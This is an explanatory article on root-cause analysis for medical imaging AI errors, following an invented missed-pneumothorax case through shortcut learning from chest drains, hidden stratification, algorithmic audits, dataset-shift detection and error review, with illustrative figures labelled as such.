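# Finding out why a medical imaging model misreads a case: forming hypotheses about its blind spots and testing them

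## What a root cause is when an imaging model misreads a scan

Hospitals use machine-learning models to help read X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, mostly alongside a radiologist, the doctor who specialises in interpreting them. When a model misreads a scan, the people who built or bought it want to know why, so that they can prevent the same mistake with other patients. This inquiry is usually called root-cause analysis. An investigator proposes a cause, works out which other images the model would get wrong if that were the cause, then collects or makes those images and runs the model on them. The practice borrows from patient safety, algorithm auditing, and machine-learning research into models that score well for bad reasons.

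In an invented case, a man comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain. His X-ray shows a pneumothorax, meaning air has got between the lung and the chest wall and the lung has partly collapsed. Nobody has treated him yet, so the image shows no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. The hospital's model, which did very well on pneumothorax in its published tests, gives the image a low score and doesn't flag it. A radiologist spots the collapsed lung some hours later.

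### From pixels to a decision

The model receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) shrank each image to 512 by 512 pixels, about 262,000 numbers, and passed it through DenseNet-121, a common type of convolutional neural network. Each layer of the network combines neighbouring values from the layer before it, so early layers respond to edges and textures and later ones to larger shapes. A final step combines the results into one score, usually between 0 and 1.

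During training, software runs the network on thousands of labelled images and, after each small batch, adjusts the network's internal weights so that its scores move closer to the labels. In the two public chest X-ray collections that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used, a language-processing program had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. A label of this kind records that the patient has a pneumothorax but not where it is in the image, so the network can use anything in the image that helps predict the label.

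To turn scores into decisions, someone picks a threshold, and the software flags every image that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but produces more false alarms. How far below the threshold the man's X-ray scored matters, because a slightly lower threshold would have caught it if it scored just under, but not if it scored close to zero.

The counts below are made up for illustration. They describe 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of them with a pneumothorax.

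| Illustrative counts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain visible | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| No pneumothorax | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, here 84 of 100, or 84%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Both depend on the threshold, unlike the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. This table isn't enough to calculate the AUROC because it records only whether each score was above or below the threshold.

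### How a good average hides a blind spot

The 84% in the table combines two very different figures. With a drain in the picture the model catches 76 of 80 cases, or 95%. Without one it catches 8 of 20, or 40%. Overall sensitivity is just the average over subgroups, weighted by how many of the diseased cases each one holds:

overall sensitivity = 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 40% = 84%

AUROC behaves the same way as long as each subgroup is compared with the same healthy images. A model with an AUROC of 0.95 on the cases with drains and 0.70 on those without would have an overall AUROC of 0.90 (illustrative figures again), and most readers would think it was a good model.

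Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, gives a similar example with scanners. Suppose 90% of the test images come from manufacturer A, on which the model's sensitivity is 100%, and 10% from manufacturer B, on which it is 50%. The overall sensitivity is 95%. At a hospital with the opposite mix, it drops to 55% (Kooi prints 54%, apparently a slip). The same arithmetic applies to the man in the emergency department. If four in five pneumothoraces there are still untreated, the invented model's sensitivity is 51%, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

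More generally, Kooi argues that every reported metric averages over many variables, including ones that nobody recorded. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A dataset has hidden stratification when it contains subsets that its labels do not distinguish and that affect how well a model performs. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers both solid and partly solid tumours, and both central and peripheral ones. If one kind is rare, a model can fail on it with little effect on its average performance.

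In several datasets, models with high overall scores did worse on some kinds of case. A hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994 had an overall sensitivity of 98.1%, but its sensitivity was 91.1% on fractures through the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% on subtle fractures (only 38 images). On a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a model had an AUROC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 on images with metal hardware and 0.76 on degenerative joint disease. The last figure was low partly because the labels marked only about 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal.

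Blind spots of this kind also occur outside bone X-rays. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that mammography models missed more abnormalities when the breast tissue showed architectural distortion, a puckering of its normal pattern, and that the effect held after accounting for breast density, race and age. Developers often lack the information to find such blind spots. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the patient and scanner data developers have. For example, a dataset may list every patient's age and sex but not record chest drains.

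Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that a model may perform poorly on a subgroup because the subgroup is rare, its labels are poor, its visual signs are subtle, or the model has learned a misleading correlation. Any of these could have contributed to the missed pneumothorax. Misleading correlations have received the most attention.

### How a treatment becomes a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder, more realistic conditions. In medical imaging, people mostly use the word for the feature the rule relies on, which predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues give the examples of pen marks around skin lesions and the position of COVID-19 patients in the scanner.

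Chest drains become a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax because of routine treatment. After a doctor inserts a drain, the next X-ray shows both the drain and whatever is left of the pneumothorax. The radiologist's report mentions both, and the image enters the training set with a positive label. Over thousands of patients, the drain comes to predict the label very well. In the test set that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain. A drain is also easy to detect because it appears as a long bright line with sharp edges, while the margin of a partly collapsed lung can be a hairline. Training favours whatever brings the model's scores closer to the labels, and the drain does this more easily than the lung.

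This shortcut is harmful because it fails the patients who most need the model. The model does best on patients with a drain, who have already been diagnosed and treated. It does worse on untreated pneumothorax, which is the dangerous kind, because those scans show no drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model performed much worse on pneumothoraces without drains, and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found the same with a second dataset. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) still treats the drain as the typical shortcut for this disease. But in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020), Graf, Sitek and colleagues report comparable performance with and without tubes for a system that first outlines the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. So an investigator cannot assume that a model missed a pneumothorax because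 it relied on the drain.

Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, so the cases without a drain may largely be the ones that are small and hard to see. A model that ignored drains altogether could still do worse on those cases. Kooi describes the same problem with lung nodules. If one hospital uses one make of scanner and also sees more of one type of nodule, poor results there could come from the scanner, the nodule or both. The illustrative table fits a model that relies on drains and a model that misses small pneumothoraces equally well.

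### Errors, failure modes and root causes

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) calls any inaccurate output of the system an algorithmic error. A failure mode is a tendency to go wrong under particular conditions, so that the errors repeat and often have similar consequences. The man's missed pneumothorax is an error, whereas twelve misses out of twenty among patients without drains would be a failure mode. One case can never establish a failure mode, and a one-off error may not belong to any.

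Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error when the model clearly reached it by a flawed route. Suppose a patient has a pneumothorax and a drain, and the model flags the image because of the drain. The flag is scored as correct, but the same route will produce a false alarm when the lung has re-expanded and the drain is still in place, and a miss when a patient has a pneumothorax but no drain. Liu and colleagues argue that such outputs signal a high risk of future errors and deserve similar caution. Some of the 76 "correct" flags in the first row of the table may therefore belong with the twelve misses in the second, but a list of wrong answers would not include them.

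Root-cause analysis is older than medical AI. Engineers developed it for industrial accidents, and hospitals adopted it for serious adverse events. AHRQ PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a primer from the US government's health-care quality agency, describes how a team reconstructs the event from records and interviews, then asks how it happened and why. The "how" consists of active errors, which occur where people interact with a complex system, and the "why" consists of latent errors, hidden problems in the organisation that made the active ones likely. In one well-known case, a patient underwent a heart procedure intended for someone with a similar name. The analysis found 17 distinct errors, including a scheduling system that identified patients by name instead of record number, which would have stayed in place if the hospital had just blamed the nurse who sent the patient to the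 procedure.

In the missed pneumothorax, the active error is the low score, and perhaps also a busy doctor's decision to take the lack of a flag as reassurance. Behind it there may be a training set full of images with chest drains, a test report with one AUROC for all pneumothoraces, and a decision to install the model in an emergency department based on that number. Many people in patient safety find the term "root cause" misleading because several flaws usually have to coincide.

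The term "root cause" is still usable if it means a condition whose change would remove an error, or a large part of a pattern of errors. A feature that merely occurs alongside the errors does not qualify. If the model depends on drains, retraining it on data where drains no longer predict the label should recover many of the twelve missed cases. If the model missed those cases because they are faint, that retraining would help little, and sharper input images might help more. Under this definition, an error can have more than one root cause, some further back in the causal chain than others, and the useful ones are those that someone can change.

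### Neighbouring practices: red-teaming and audit

Root-cause analysis works backwards from a known failure, whereas red-teaming starts without one. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as organised testing to find weaknesses in an AI system, usually under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. A red team given the pneumothorax model would not know about the man in the emergency department. It might try rotated images, unusual patients or misplaced side markers, and any failure would count as a result, even if no one could explain it. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, criticises the use of the term for all testing, when red-teaming is only one phase of it.

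An algorithmic audit is wider than either. Liu and colleagues adapt theirs from a general framework for AI and divide it into five stages: scoping (establishing what the system is for and whom it should help), mapping (of the clinical pathway and its risks), artefact collection (gathering datasets and documents), testing the model, and reflection (deciding what to do about the results). Auditors examine both the model and its surroundings, including how staff use the output, and they can do so before anything has gone wrong. Purkayastha, Trivedi and Gichoya (2020), in *Failures Hiding in Success for Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, use "audit" more narrowly to mean an in-depth examination of false positives and false negatives, with a radiologist and an engineer reading the failed cases together.

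In practice the three overlap. A red team may find a failure that a root-cause analysis then explains. Liu and colleagues mention root-cause analysis as an extra step within an audit, to find out whether errors arose because staff used the system for a purpose it wasn't intended for.

### Why a radiologist's mistakes are a poor guide

Radiologists also miss abnormalities, including pneumothoraces. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts the day-to-day error rate at 3–5% of reported studies and divides the errors into two kinds. Perceptual errors, in which the radiologist doesn't notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect, make up 60–80% of the total, and the rest are cognitive errors, in which the radiologist sees the abnormality but misjudges what it means. Brady also cites a review of 1,269 errors at a US Army medical centre. In 42% of them, the radiologist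 simply failed to report something visible, and another 22% were due to "satisfaction of search", where the reader finds one abnormality and stops looking for others.

A network processes every pixel of its input each time and cannot lose attention partway through. Liu and colleagues conclude in a viewpoint article, without testing it, that AI is not susceptible to incomplete search or satisfaction of search. Even if they are right, the input is often a shrunken copy of the original image, so a network can process all of it and still miss detail that has been blurred, such as at the edge of a lung.

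Comparisons show that radiologists and AI models make different mistakes. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a fracture detector on children with brittle bones. Five or more radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76, including 52 fractures that the AI had missed. *A Systematic Review*, on AI for lung nodules in chest X-rays, describes a study in which the AI would have missed 68 nodules that radiologists found, but found 91 that they missed.

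The mistakes may also differ in severity. A press release from RSNA, the North American radiology society, describes a comparison on 1,961 chest X-rays in which the AI's mistakes were, on average, clinically more severe than the radiologists'. When its threshold was set to catch at least 98% of abnormal X-rays, the AI had fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports. But according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, it had more when its sensitivity was close to the radiologists' 87.2%.

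The model could give the collapsed lung of the man in the emergency department a score near zero even if every doctor who looked at the film could see it plainly. Asking what might have fooled a radiologist is therefore a weak way to begin.

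## Reproducing the error and ruling out causes outside the model

A low score can come from the neural network itself, but also from a damaged file, a wrong diagnosis or a scan the product was not built for. The last three are easier to check than a blind spot, so an investigator starts with them. Liu and colleagues warn that staff who don't know AI systems well may blame every error on the algorithm's design. They want clinical auditors to be able to tell faults in the algorithm from faults in the input or use, which are the only ones a hospital can prevent.

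Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harm back to everything that could have caused it. In their tree for a scan read with AI support, a wrong output comes from a problem with the input or the model. Input problems include random variation in how staff took the scan, the wrong file format or protocol, an incomplete transfer and tampering. Either can produce the error alone, so finding a problem with the input doesn't rule out a problem with the model.

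### Preserve the case, then run it again

Hospitals store scans as DICOM files, which contain the pixels and a header describing the patient, the machine and how to display the image. The investigator keeps the original file from the X-ray machine, the copy that reached the AI system, the model's version number and threshold, its score for the case, and the time the result appeared on screen. This is urgent because vendors update their software and archives sometimes compress or convert images. If the product has several components, such as one that outlines the lungs and another that classifies them, Liu and colleagues advise collecting material on each.

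Public databases cannot replace this record. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined incident reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found it unclear whether, or to what extent, the events were related to the AI device. One blood glucose monitor had 275 reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions, but many of those were user errors, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips.

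Suppose the man's X-ray scored 0.08 and the threshold was 0.50 (illustrative numbers, like all the scores in this case). The investigator runs the original file through the same model version with the same settings. If the score is 0.08 again, the error is reproducible. Differences in the last decimal places don't matter, since graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order.

If the model scores the case 0.81 when rerun, it can detect this pneumothorax, and the copy of the file, the software version or a setting was different on the day. The investigator changes these one at a time until the original score of 0.08 comes back. If the log already holds a score of 0.81 but no flag appeared, the fault is in the software that displays results. A score of 0.47 would suggest that the threshold might not suit this hospital, but no sensible threshold would catch 0.08.

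### Check the diagnosis and the use

The radiologist who reported the pneumothorax could be wrong, since a fold of skin can look much like the edge of a collapsed lung. The report could also describe a different X-ray, perhaps one taken an hour later, when more air had leaked out. To check, at least two radiologists read the original X-ray without knowing the first report or the model's score. If they agree that the pneumothorax is visible, the reference diagnosis stands. If they disagree, the case is a poor starting point, because any explanation would depend on a disputed label. A CT scan from the same morning can show that the man had a pneumothorax, but not that it was visible on this X-ray.

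Errors gathered from routine use often have weaker labels than this. Liu and colleagues note that hospitals do not routinely establish the correct diagnosis for every case, so an auditor may have to rely on incident reports and user feedback, and should state the limitations of these sources.

The developer's statement of intended use describes the disease, patients, setting and users that the product is for. The case passes this check if the statement covers an adult in an emergency department, this type of X-ray, and what the doctors did with the result. If the developer sells the product only to move urgent films up the radiologist's queue, an unflagged film keeps its usual place in the queue. A doctor who concludes that an unflagged film is normal is then using the product for something it was not designed to do.

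The statement can be hard to find. *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many manufacturers still do not publish theirs. Information about risks is even scarcer. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that manufacturers gave no bias assessment for 91.3% of 691 devices and listed potential health risks for only 6.1%. A hospital will often have to ask the developer directly.

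The last check is how staff acted on the output, which can't explain the score but may explain the delay. The system's log should show when the result appeared, who opened it and what they did next. If the doctor followed the hospital's procedure and would have done the same without the software, using the output did not cause the delay. If the doctor suspected a pneumothorax but dropped the idea because no flag appeared, over-reliance contributed, and the investigator has to explain that as well as the low score. Over-reliance is a use-related problem, and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that use-related problems and insufficient information were associated with a higher risk of recall.

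### Look at the image the network received

Software converts, crops, shrinks and rescales the X-ray image before it reaches the network. The radiologist who notices the miss is looking at the original, so they can't see a fault in any of these steps. The most useful check is to ask the developer for the grid of numbers that entered the network and display it as a picture.

The first thing to check is the view. A chest X-ray can be taken from back to front, front to back or side to side, with the patient standing or lying down. The air in a pneumothorax rises, so it tends to collect at the top of the lung when the patient stands, but at the front when the patient lies face up, where it may leave no clear edge. Header labels are sometimes wrong, so software that selects images by label can pass on a side view as a frontal one. The view is not the cause if the image itself shows a view the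 product accepts and the model flags pneumothoraces in other images taken the same way.

Networks usually need an image of a fixed shape, and some software trims the edges to produce one. Trimming off the top of the lungs may remove the only visible sign of a small pneumothorax. If the trimmed image still shows both lungs in full, cropping can be ruled out as the cause of the error.

An inverted greyscale is harder to notice. DICOM files can use low numbers for either black or white, and a header field records which. Viewing software reads the field and displays both kinds correctly, but a conversion program that ignores it can send the network a negative, with white lungs and black bones. If the image the network receives has dark lungs and pale bones, as the training images did, inversion is not the cause.

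Stogiannos and colleagues add rotation, motion, foreign objects, and differences in brightness, contrast and resolution to the list of things that can disturb a model in real use. The investigator corrects any such fault and runs the image again. If turning the negative back into a positive raises the score from 0.08 to 0.81, the conversion step is a root cause of the miss. Other patients' images from the same machine then need checking, because a conversion fault seldom affects just one. If the corrected image still scores 0.08, the inversion was a real fault but did not cause this miss.

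Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, call this kind of sudden failure a hard failure. When an input is far outside the range of the training data, such as an unreadable image, the model can give a confident wrong answer even if it works normally on every other patient. They contrast this with soft failure, in which performance declines gradually as the data change.

### The audit's five stages and who can carry them out

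These checks fit into Liu and colleagues' medical algorithmic audit, which has five stages. A developer and a hospital can do different things at each stage, mainly because only the developer can change the model.

| Stage | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Identify the intended use; define the effect on care that the hospital wants | Define the intended use; anticipate its effect on care |
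| Mapping | Chart the clinical pathway, relevant patient groups and sources of unusual images; look up published risks | List known risks from published and unpublished evidence and from knowledge of the training data |
| Artefact collection | Describe the data from the system's use at the hospital | Describe the training and test data |
| Testing | Review errors and compare subgroups; alter inputs if access allows | Review errors and compare subgroups; alter inputs to provoke failures |
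| Reflection | Add human oversight, restrict use or withdraw the system | Retrain the model, move its threshold, or change the workflow or intended use |

During scoping, the auditor also names outcomes so serious that they should never occur. Mapping ends with a ranking of the risks, and Liu and colleagues cite a published audit of a hip-fracture detector as a worked example of this step. For the missed pneumothorax, the most useful document is the data flow diagram, gathered during artefact collection. It shows an image's path from the scanner to the algorithm and lists every preprocessing step and the rules for rejecting poor images. A hospital that already has this diagram knows where to look for cropping or inversion.

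Liu and colleagues give the complete training data a low priority. A deep network can make almost no errors on the images it learnt from and still do badly in a hospital, so its training errors are a poor guide to its errors there. A datasheet describing how the developer collected and labelled those images is easier to share, and it may point to a likely failure, such as errors on a group of patients with few examples.

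Nobody has settled who should run such an audit, which takes both clinical and computing skills. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends that each imaging department appoint a suitably trained radiologist to run audits regularly, but Liu and colleagues report concern that few clinicians have the training.

### Testing with and without access to the model's internals

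With black-box access, an investigator can submit images and see the outputs, usually through a web portal or a programming interface. White-box access also includes the code and the network's weights, but developers rarely grant it because they want to protect their intellectual property. Liu and colleagues argue that black-box access offers most of the benefit, and that developers should provide it so that hospitals can test a system on their own images.

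Black-box access seems to be enough for the checks described so far, since rerunning a file, correcting its greyscale or restoring a cropped edge requires only the ability to submit an image. But if the system returns only "flag" or "no flag", the investigator cannot tell a score of 0.08 from one of 0.49, or see that a correction has raised the score from 0.08 to 0.45. Black-box access also does not normally include the preprocessed image, so the developer has to export it.

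White-box access lets an investigator calculate which pixels most affect the score, or follow an image through the network's layers. This can suggest causes much faster than trial and error, but differences inside a network do not always affect the score. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) examined two public chest X-ray models that summarise each image in 1,024 numbers, then combine these into 18 outputs. The researchers changed the 1,024 numbers only in ways that cancel out in the final step, so every output stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor comparing the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while one comparing outputs raised none. An unusual pattern inside the network can therefore suggest a cause, but the investigator still needs to show that it changes the score.

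Mercolli and colleagues want vendors to share their risk evaluations and to say which robustness tests they ran and under what conditions. Without that information, they argue, a clinic has to assume the worst about the software.

### When the errors begin after a change

The man's X-ray may be one of several misses since the department replaced its X-ray machine or began to serve a new clinic. To check, the investigator compares the dates of the errors with those of changes in scanners, software, model version, staff and patients. A cluster of errors just after one change suggests that the change caused them, although hospitals often change several things at once.

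Researchers use the term dataset shift for a difference between the data used to validate a model and the data it now receives. If *X* stands for the image and *Y* for the diagnosis, a prevalence shift is a change in P(*Y*), the share of patients who have the disease, while images of diseased and healthy patients look the same as before. A covariate shift is a change in P(*X*), the images themselves, while any given image still implies the same diagnosis. New scanners and a younger population both cause covariate shift in this sense. (Usage varies: *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) treats a change of equipment as a separate type, in which the same disease looks different.)

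A change in prevalence can make a model seem to have got worse even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The illustrative model in the last section had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 90%. With 100 pneumothoraces among 1,000 X-rays, it misses 16, and 48% of its flags are correct. If a new clinic raises the number to 200 in 1,000, it misses 32, and staff may well conclude that the model has got worse. If the number falls to 20, only about 15% of its flags are correct, and staff complain of false alarms.

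Prevalence also affects how closely a score matches the actual probability of disease. Guan and colleagues describe seven models for acute kidney injury that continued to rank patients equally well over nine years while their predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it would not have revealed the problem.

The earlier example of an emergency department with mostly untreated patients differs from a prevalence shift because the diseased images themselves look different, which lowers sensitivity.

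Each type of shift calls for a different remedy. Adjusting the scores can often correct for a change in prevalence. But Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) that this assumes nothing else has changed. If the cause is a new scanner, the adjustment can make the model considerably worse. Methods that make images from different scanners look alike don't correct for a change in prevalence.

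### Telling a change in prevalence from a change in the images

Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method for identifying the type of shift without diagnoses for the new images. The method needs a batch of recent images and a reference set that represents the data on which the developer validated the model. It uses the model's outputs and a second network, an encoder, that converts each image into a list of features. The encoder is self-supervised, meaning it learnt from unlabelled images, so its features reflect general properties such as the scanner or the patient's sex, as well as signs of disease.

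1. Compare the model's outputs. For each class, such as "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the predicted probabilities have the same distribution in both sets.
2. Compare the image features. The encoder's output, reduced to 32 numbers per image, goes into a test called maximum mean discrepancy, explained below.
3. Decide whether there is any shift. The more tests there are, the likelier a false alarm, so the method divides the usual 0.05 significance level by the number of tests. With two classes there are three tests, and one of them must give a p-value below about 0.017.
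4. If there is a shift, estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs.
5. Resample the reference set so that it has the estimated prevalence.
6. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, the method attributes the shift to prevalence alone. If it remains, there is a covariate shift.
7. In that case, compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling and now match, the verdict is a mixed shift, of prevalence and images together. Otherwise it is covariate shift only.

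Step 2 scores the similarity of two images between 0 and 1, according to how close their features are, and then calculates:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same source, the result is close to zero. The software tests whether a larger value could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the images between the two sets and recalculating the value.

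Step 4 estimates a weight *w* for each class, which is its new prevalence divided by its old one. Applying the right weights in reverse to the model's predictions on the new images recovers the old prevalence on average. With a perfect model and a disease whose prevalence has risen from 10% to 20%, *w* for the disease is 2, because halving 20% gives 10%. Real models give probabilities instead of certainties, so the software searches for the weights that fit best.

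Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on two chest X-ray collections labelled for pneumonia, a mammography collection from six scanners, and a set of retinal photographs from three public sources. They created shifts by choosing which images to include, for example by raising the share of diseased patients, of women or of one make of scanner. They repeated each test 200 times and counted how often the method identified the right type of shift.

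Neither comparison was enough alone. Comparing outputs detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of women in the chest X-ray sets, and comparing features detected fewer than half of the prevalence shifts. Using both, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. It correctly identified an average of 89% of changes in scanner or image source with 500 images (or 250 mammography examinations). With 1,000 images, it correctly identified 85% of mixed shifts overall, but only 77% of those that combined scanner and prevalence changes on PadChest, the larger chest X-ray collection.

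That lower figure may matter most in practice, since *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* describes joint shifts as more common than not. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, for example, the model performed worse at new sites, where both the patients' ages and the share of malignant cases differed. Malignant cases made up 36 of 78 in the original hospital's test set, 27 of 103 at a second hospital, and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. Because age and malignancy rate changed together, nobody could attribute a drop between those datasets to a single cause.

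Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) later presented the work under the same title at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference that publishes its peer reviews. One reviewer first recommended rejection, partly because without labels it is hard to tell a real change in prevalence from a model that generalises poorly to new data. The researchers replied that a monitoring tool has to work without labels, which can take weeks to arrive. They added that the method also uses features because changes in prevalence and in image quality can affect outputs in similar ways. The reviewer then accepted the paper. The objection still has some force, because step 4 relies on the model's own probabilities and assumes that diseased images look as they did before, which may not be true with a new scanner.

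Another reviewer observed that nobody had tested whether knowing the type of shift leads to a better correction. The reviewer added that the type may be too coarse to explain what has changed. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population. They suggest adding recorded details such as scanner model and patient age, but these can reveal changes only in what the hospital records. The method might also miss a change confined to patients with the disease, such as fewer of them having drains, if those patients make up a small part of the batch.

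A hospital could run the method without access to the model's weights if the system returns probabilities and the developer supplies a suitable reference set. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* cautions that detecting shift may be harder for outside auditors than for manufacturers, because it requires technical knowledge of the product.

Detecting a shift in the data does not show that it caused the errors. Badea and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including changes of contrast, blur and rotation. Monitoring internal features raised an alarm in 97% of conditions, and monitoring outputs did so in 52%. But the features predicted how much the models' probability errors grew no better than guessing the average increase. Both models fell short of the minimum accuracy the researchers had set, so the exact rates may not carry over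 to a good clinical system.

Once diagnoses are available, the investigator can measure performance before and after the change, preferably by subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called SHIFT, which first tests whether performance has dropped by more than a chosen amount in any subgroup above a chosen size. It then tests which recorded variables could account for the drop. SHIFT keeps every explanation that the tests do not reject, so a small dataset can leave several, and an expert still has to find out which is the real cause.

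### Deciding whether to suspect the model

The investigation can stop here if correcting something outside the model brings the score above the threshold and the same correction works for other affected patients. If a correction only raises the score from 0.08 to 0.35, the fault contributed but something else is still wrong. Confirming that the scanner changed is also not enough, because the investigator still needs to know which property of the new images the network handles badly.

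In the invented case, the original file scores 0.08 again on the same version of the model, and three radiologists can see the edge of the lung on it. The intended use covers emergency patients, and the exported picture shows a standing frontal view with both lungs complete and the greyscale correct. The department has had the same X-ray machine since before it installed the software, and no other recorded change preceded the miss. The investigator now has good reason to suspect the network, but not yet to blame the missing drain rather than the size of the pneumothorax. Deciding between them requires looking at other cases that the model got wrong.

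## Forming hypotheses by reviewing errors

Reviewers start with what Liu and colleagues call exploratory error analysis. They examine every false negative (a diseased case the model failed to flag) and every false positive (a healthy case it flagged), looking for recurring features and for individual mistakes that no competent doctor would make, such as missing a badly broken bone. Such a mistake suggests that the model relies on something other than the signs doctors look for.

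Suppose the 1,000 illustrative X-rays in the first section came from the man's hospital. The model missed 16 of the 100 pneumothoraces and raised 90 false alarms, which leaves 106 images to read. A radiologist will recognise signs of earlier surgery, and an engineer may notice that several of the images have the same unusual size.

### Comparing errors with correct cases

Of the 16 missed pneumothoraces, 12 (75%) show no chest drain. The reviewers need to compare that figure with the share of all pneumothoraces that have no drain. That share is only 20%, so something about these cases makes the model miss them more often. To make this comparison, the reviewers also have to label the cases the model read correctly, which is usually most of the work.

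The reviewers compare each missed pneumothorax with one that the model flagged, in a patient of similar age and build who had the same type of X-ray. Anything that still differs between the two images is a candidate cause. But reviewers who match on the size of the pneumothorax can't discover that size matters, so they also need a second set of matches chosen without regard to size. They should write down what they see before learning which images the model got wrong, because people look harder for oddities in an image they know the model got wrong.

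The reviewers at the invented hospital grade the 20 drain-free pneumothoraces by size. The model flagged six of the eight large ones but only two of the 12 small ones. The man's pneumothorax is among the ten small ones it missed. So the model may simply be bad at detecting small pneumothoraces.

The false alarms suggest that the model relies on the drain. Ten of the 900 X-rays without a pneumothorax show a drain still in place after the lung has re-expanded. The model flagged five of those ten, compared with 85 of the other 890, or about 10%. Difficulty detecting small pneumothoraces wouldn't explain those five flags, unless some of these patients still had a little air that the radiologist didn't report. The review doesn't rule out either explanation.

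### The hip fracture audit

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) reviewed the errors of a model that detects hip fractures. They knew of no earlier published audit of a medical AI system. The model was a 172-layer DenseNet, a deeper version of the network type described earlier. It was trained on 45,786 X-ray images of single hips, taken at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia between 2005 and 2015. Of these, 4,861 (11%) showed a fracture at the upper end of the thigh bone. The researchers excluded hips with metal implants.

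For the main test, they randomly chose 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without from other patients in the hospital's emergency department. They established which hips were broken from X-ray reports, later scans and surgical records, with at least six months of follow-up. The model's AUROC was 0.994, against 0.969 for five radiologists. At the chosen threshold, the model made ten errors in 400 hips. It missed nine fractures (95.5% sensitivity) and flagged one unbroken hip (99.5% specificity).

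The researchers compared the model's performance across subgroups chosen in advance, defined by sex, age, and the position and severity of the fracture. The model didn't appear to do badly in any of them. Among the age groups, its AUROC was lowest in patients over 80, at 0.988, but the radiologists also did worst in that group. On subtle fractures, its AUROC was 0.964, below the radiologists' 0.982, but there were only nine such fractures.

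A radiologist then reviewed all ten errors and noticed that abnormal bones and joints came up too often. The dataset didn't label these abnormalities, so the team went back through the 400 images to look for them. They found six hips with either a severely deformed ball of the joint or the abnormal bone texture of Paget's disease, a disorder of bone renewal. The model had misread three of the six, missing two fractures and raising its only false alarm.

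| Hip fracture audit | Errors | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal bones or joints | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| All other hips | 7 | 394 | 1.8% |
| Whole test set | 10 | 400 | 2.5% |

Nobody could have calculated the 50% without the extra labelling, because a list of errors leaves out the three similar hips that the model read correctly.

Six cases are too few to measure an error rate. One more or one fewer mistake would have changed the rate from 50% to 67% or 33%, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%. The rate is also somewhat circular, because it includes the errors that suggested the subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that readers may doubt the statistical reliability of such findings, but say they were looking for possible sources of poor performance, not trying to prove an effect. That seems fair, provided nobody quotes 50% as the error rate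 for patients with Paget's disease.

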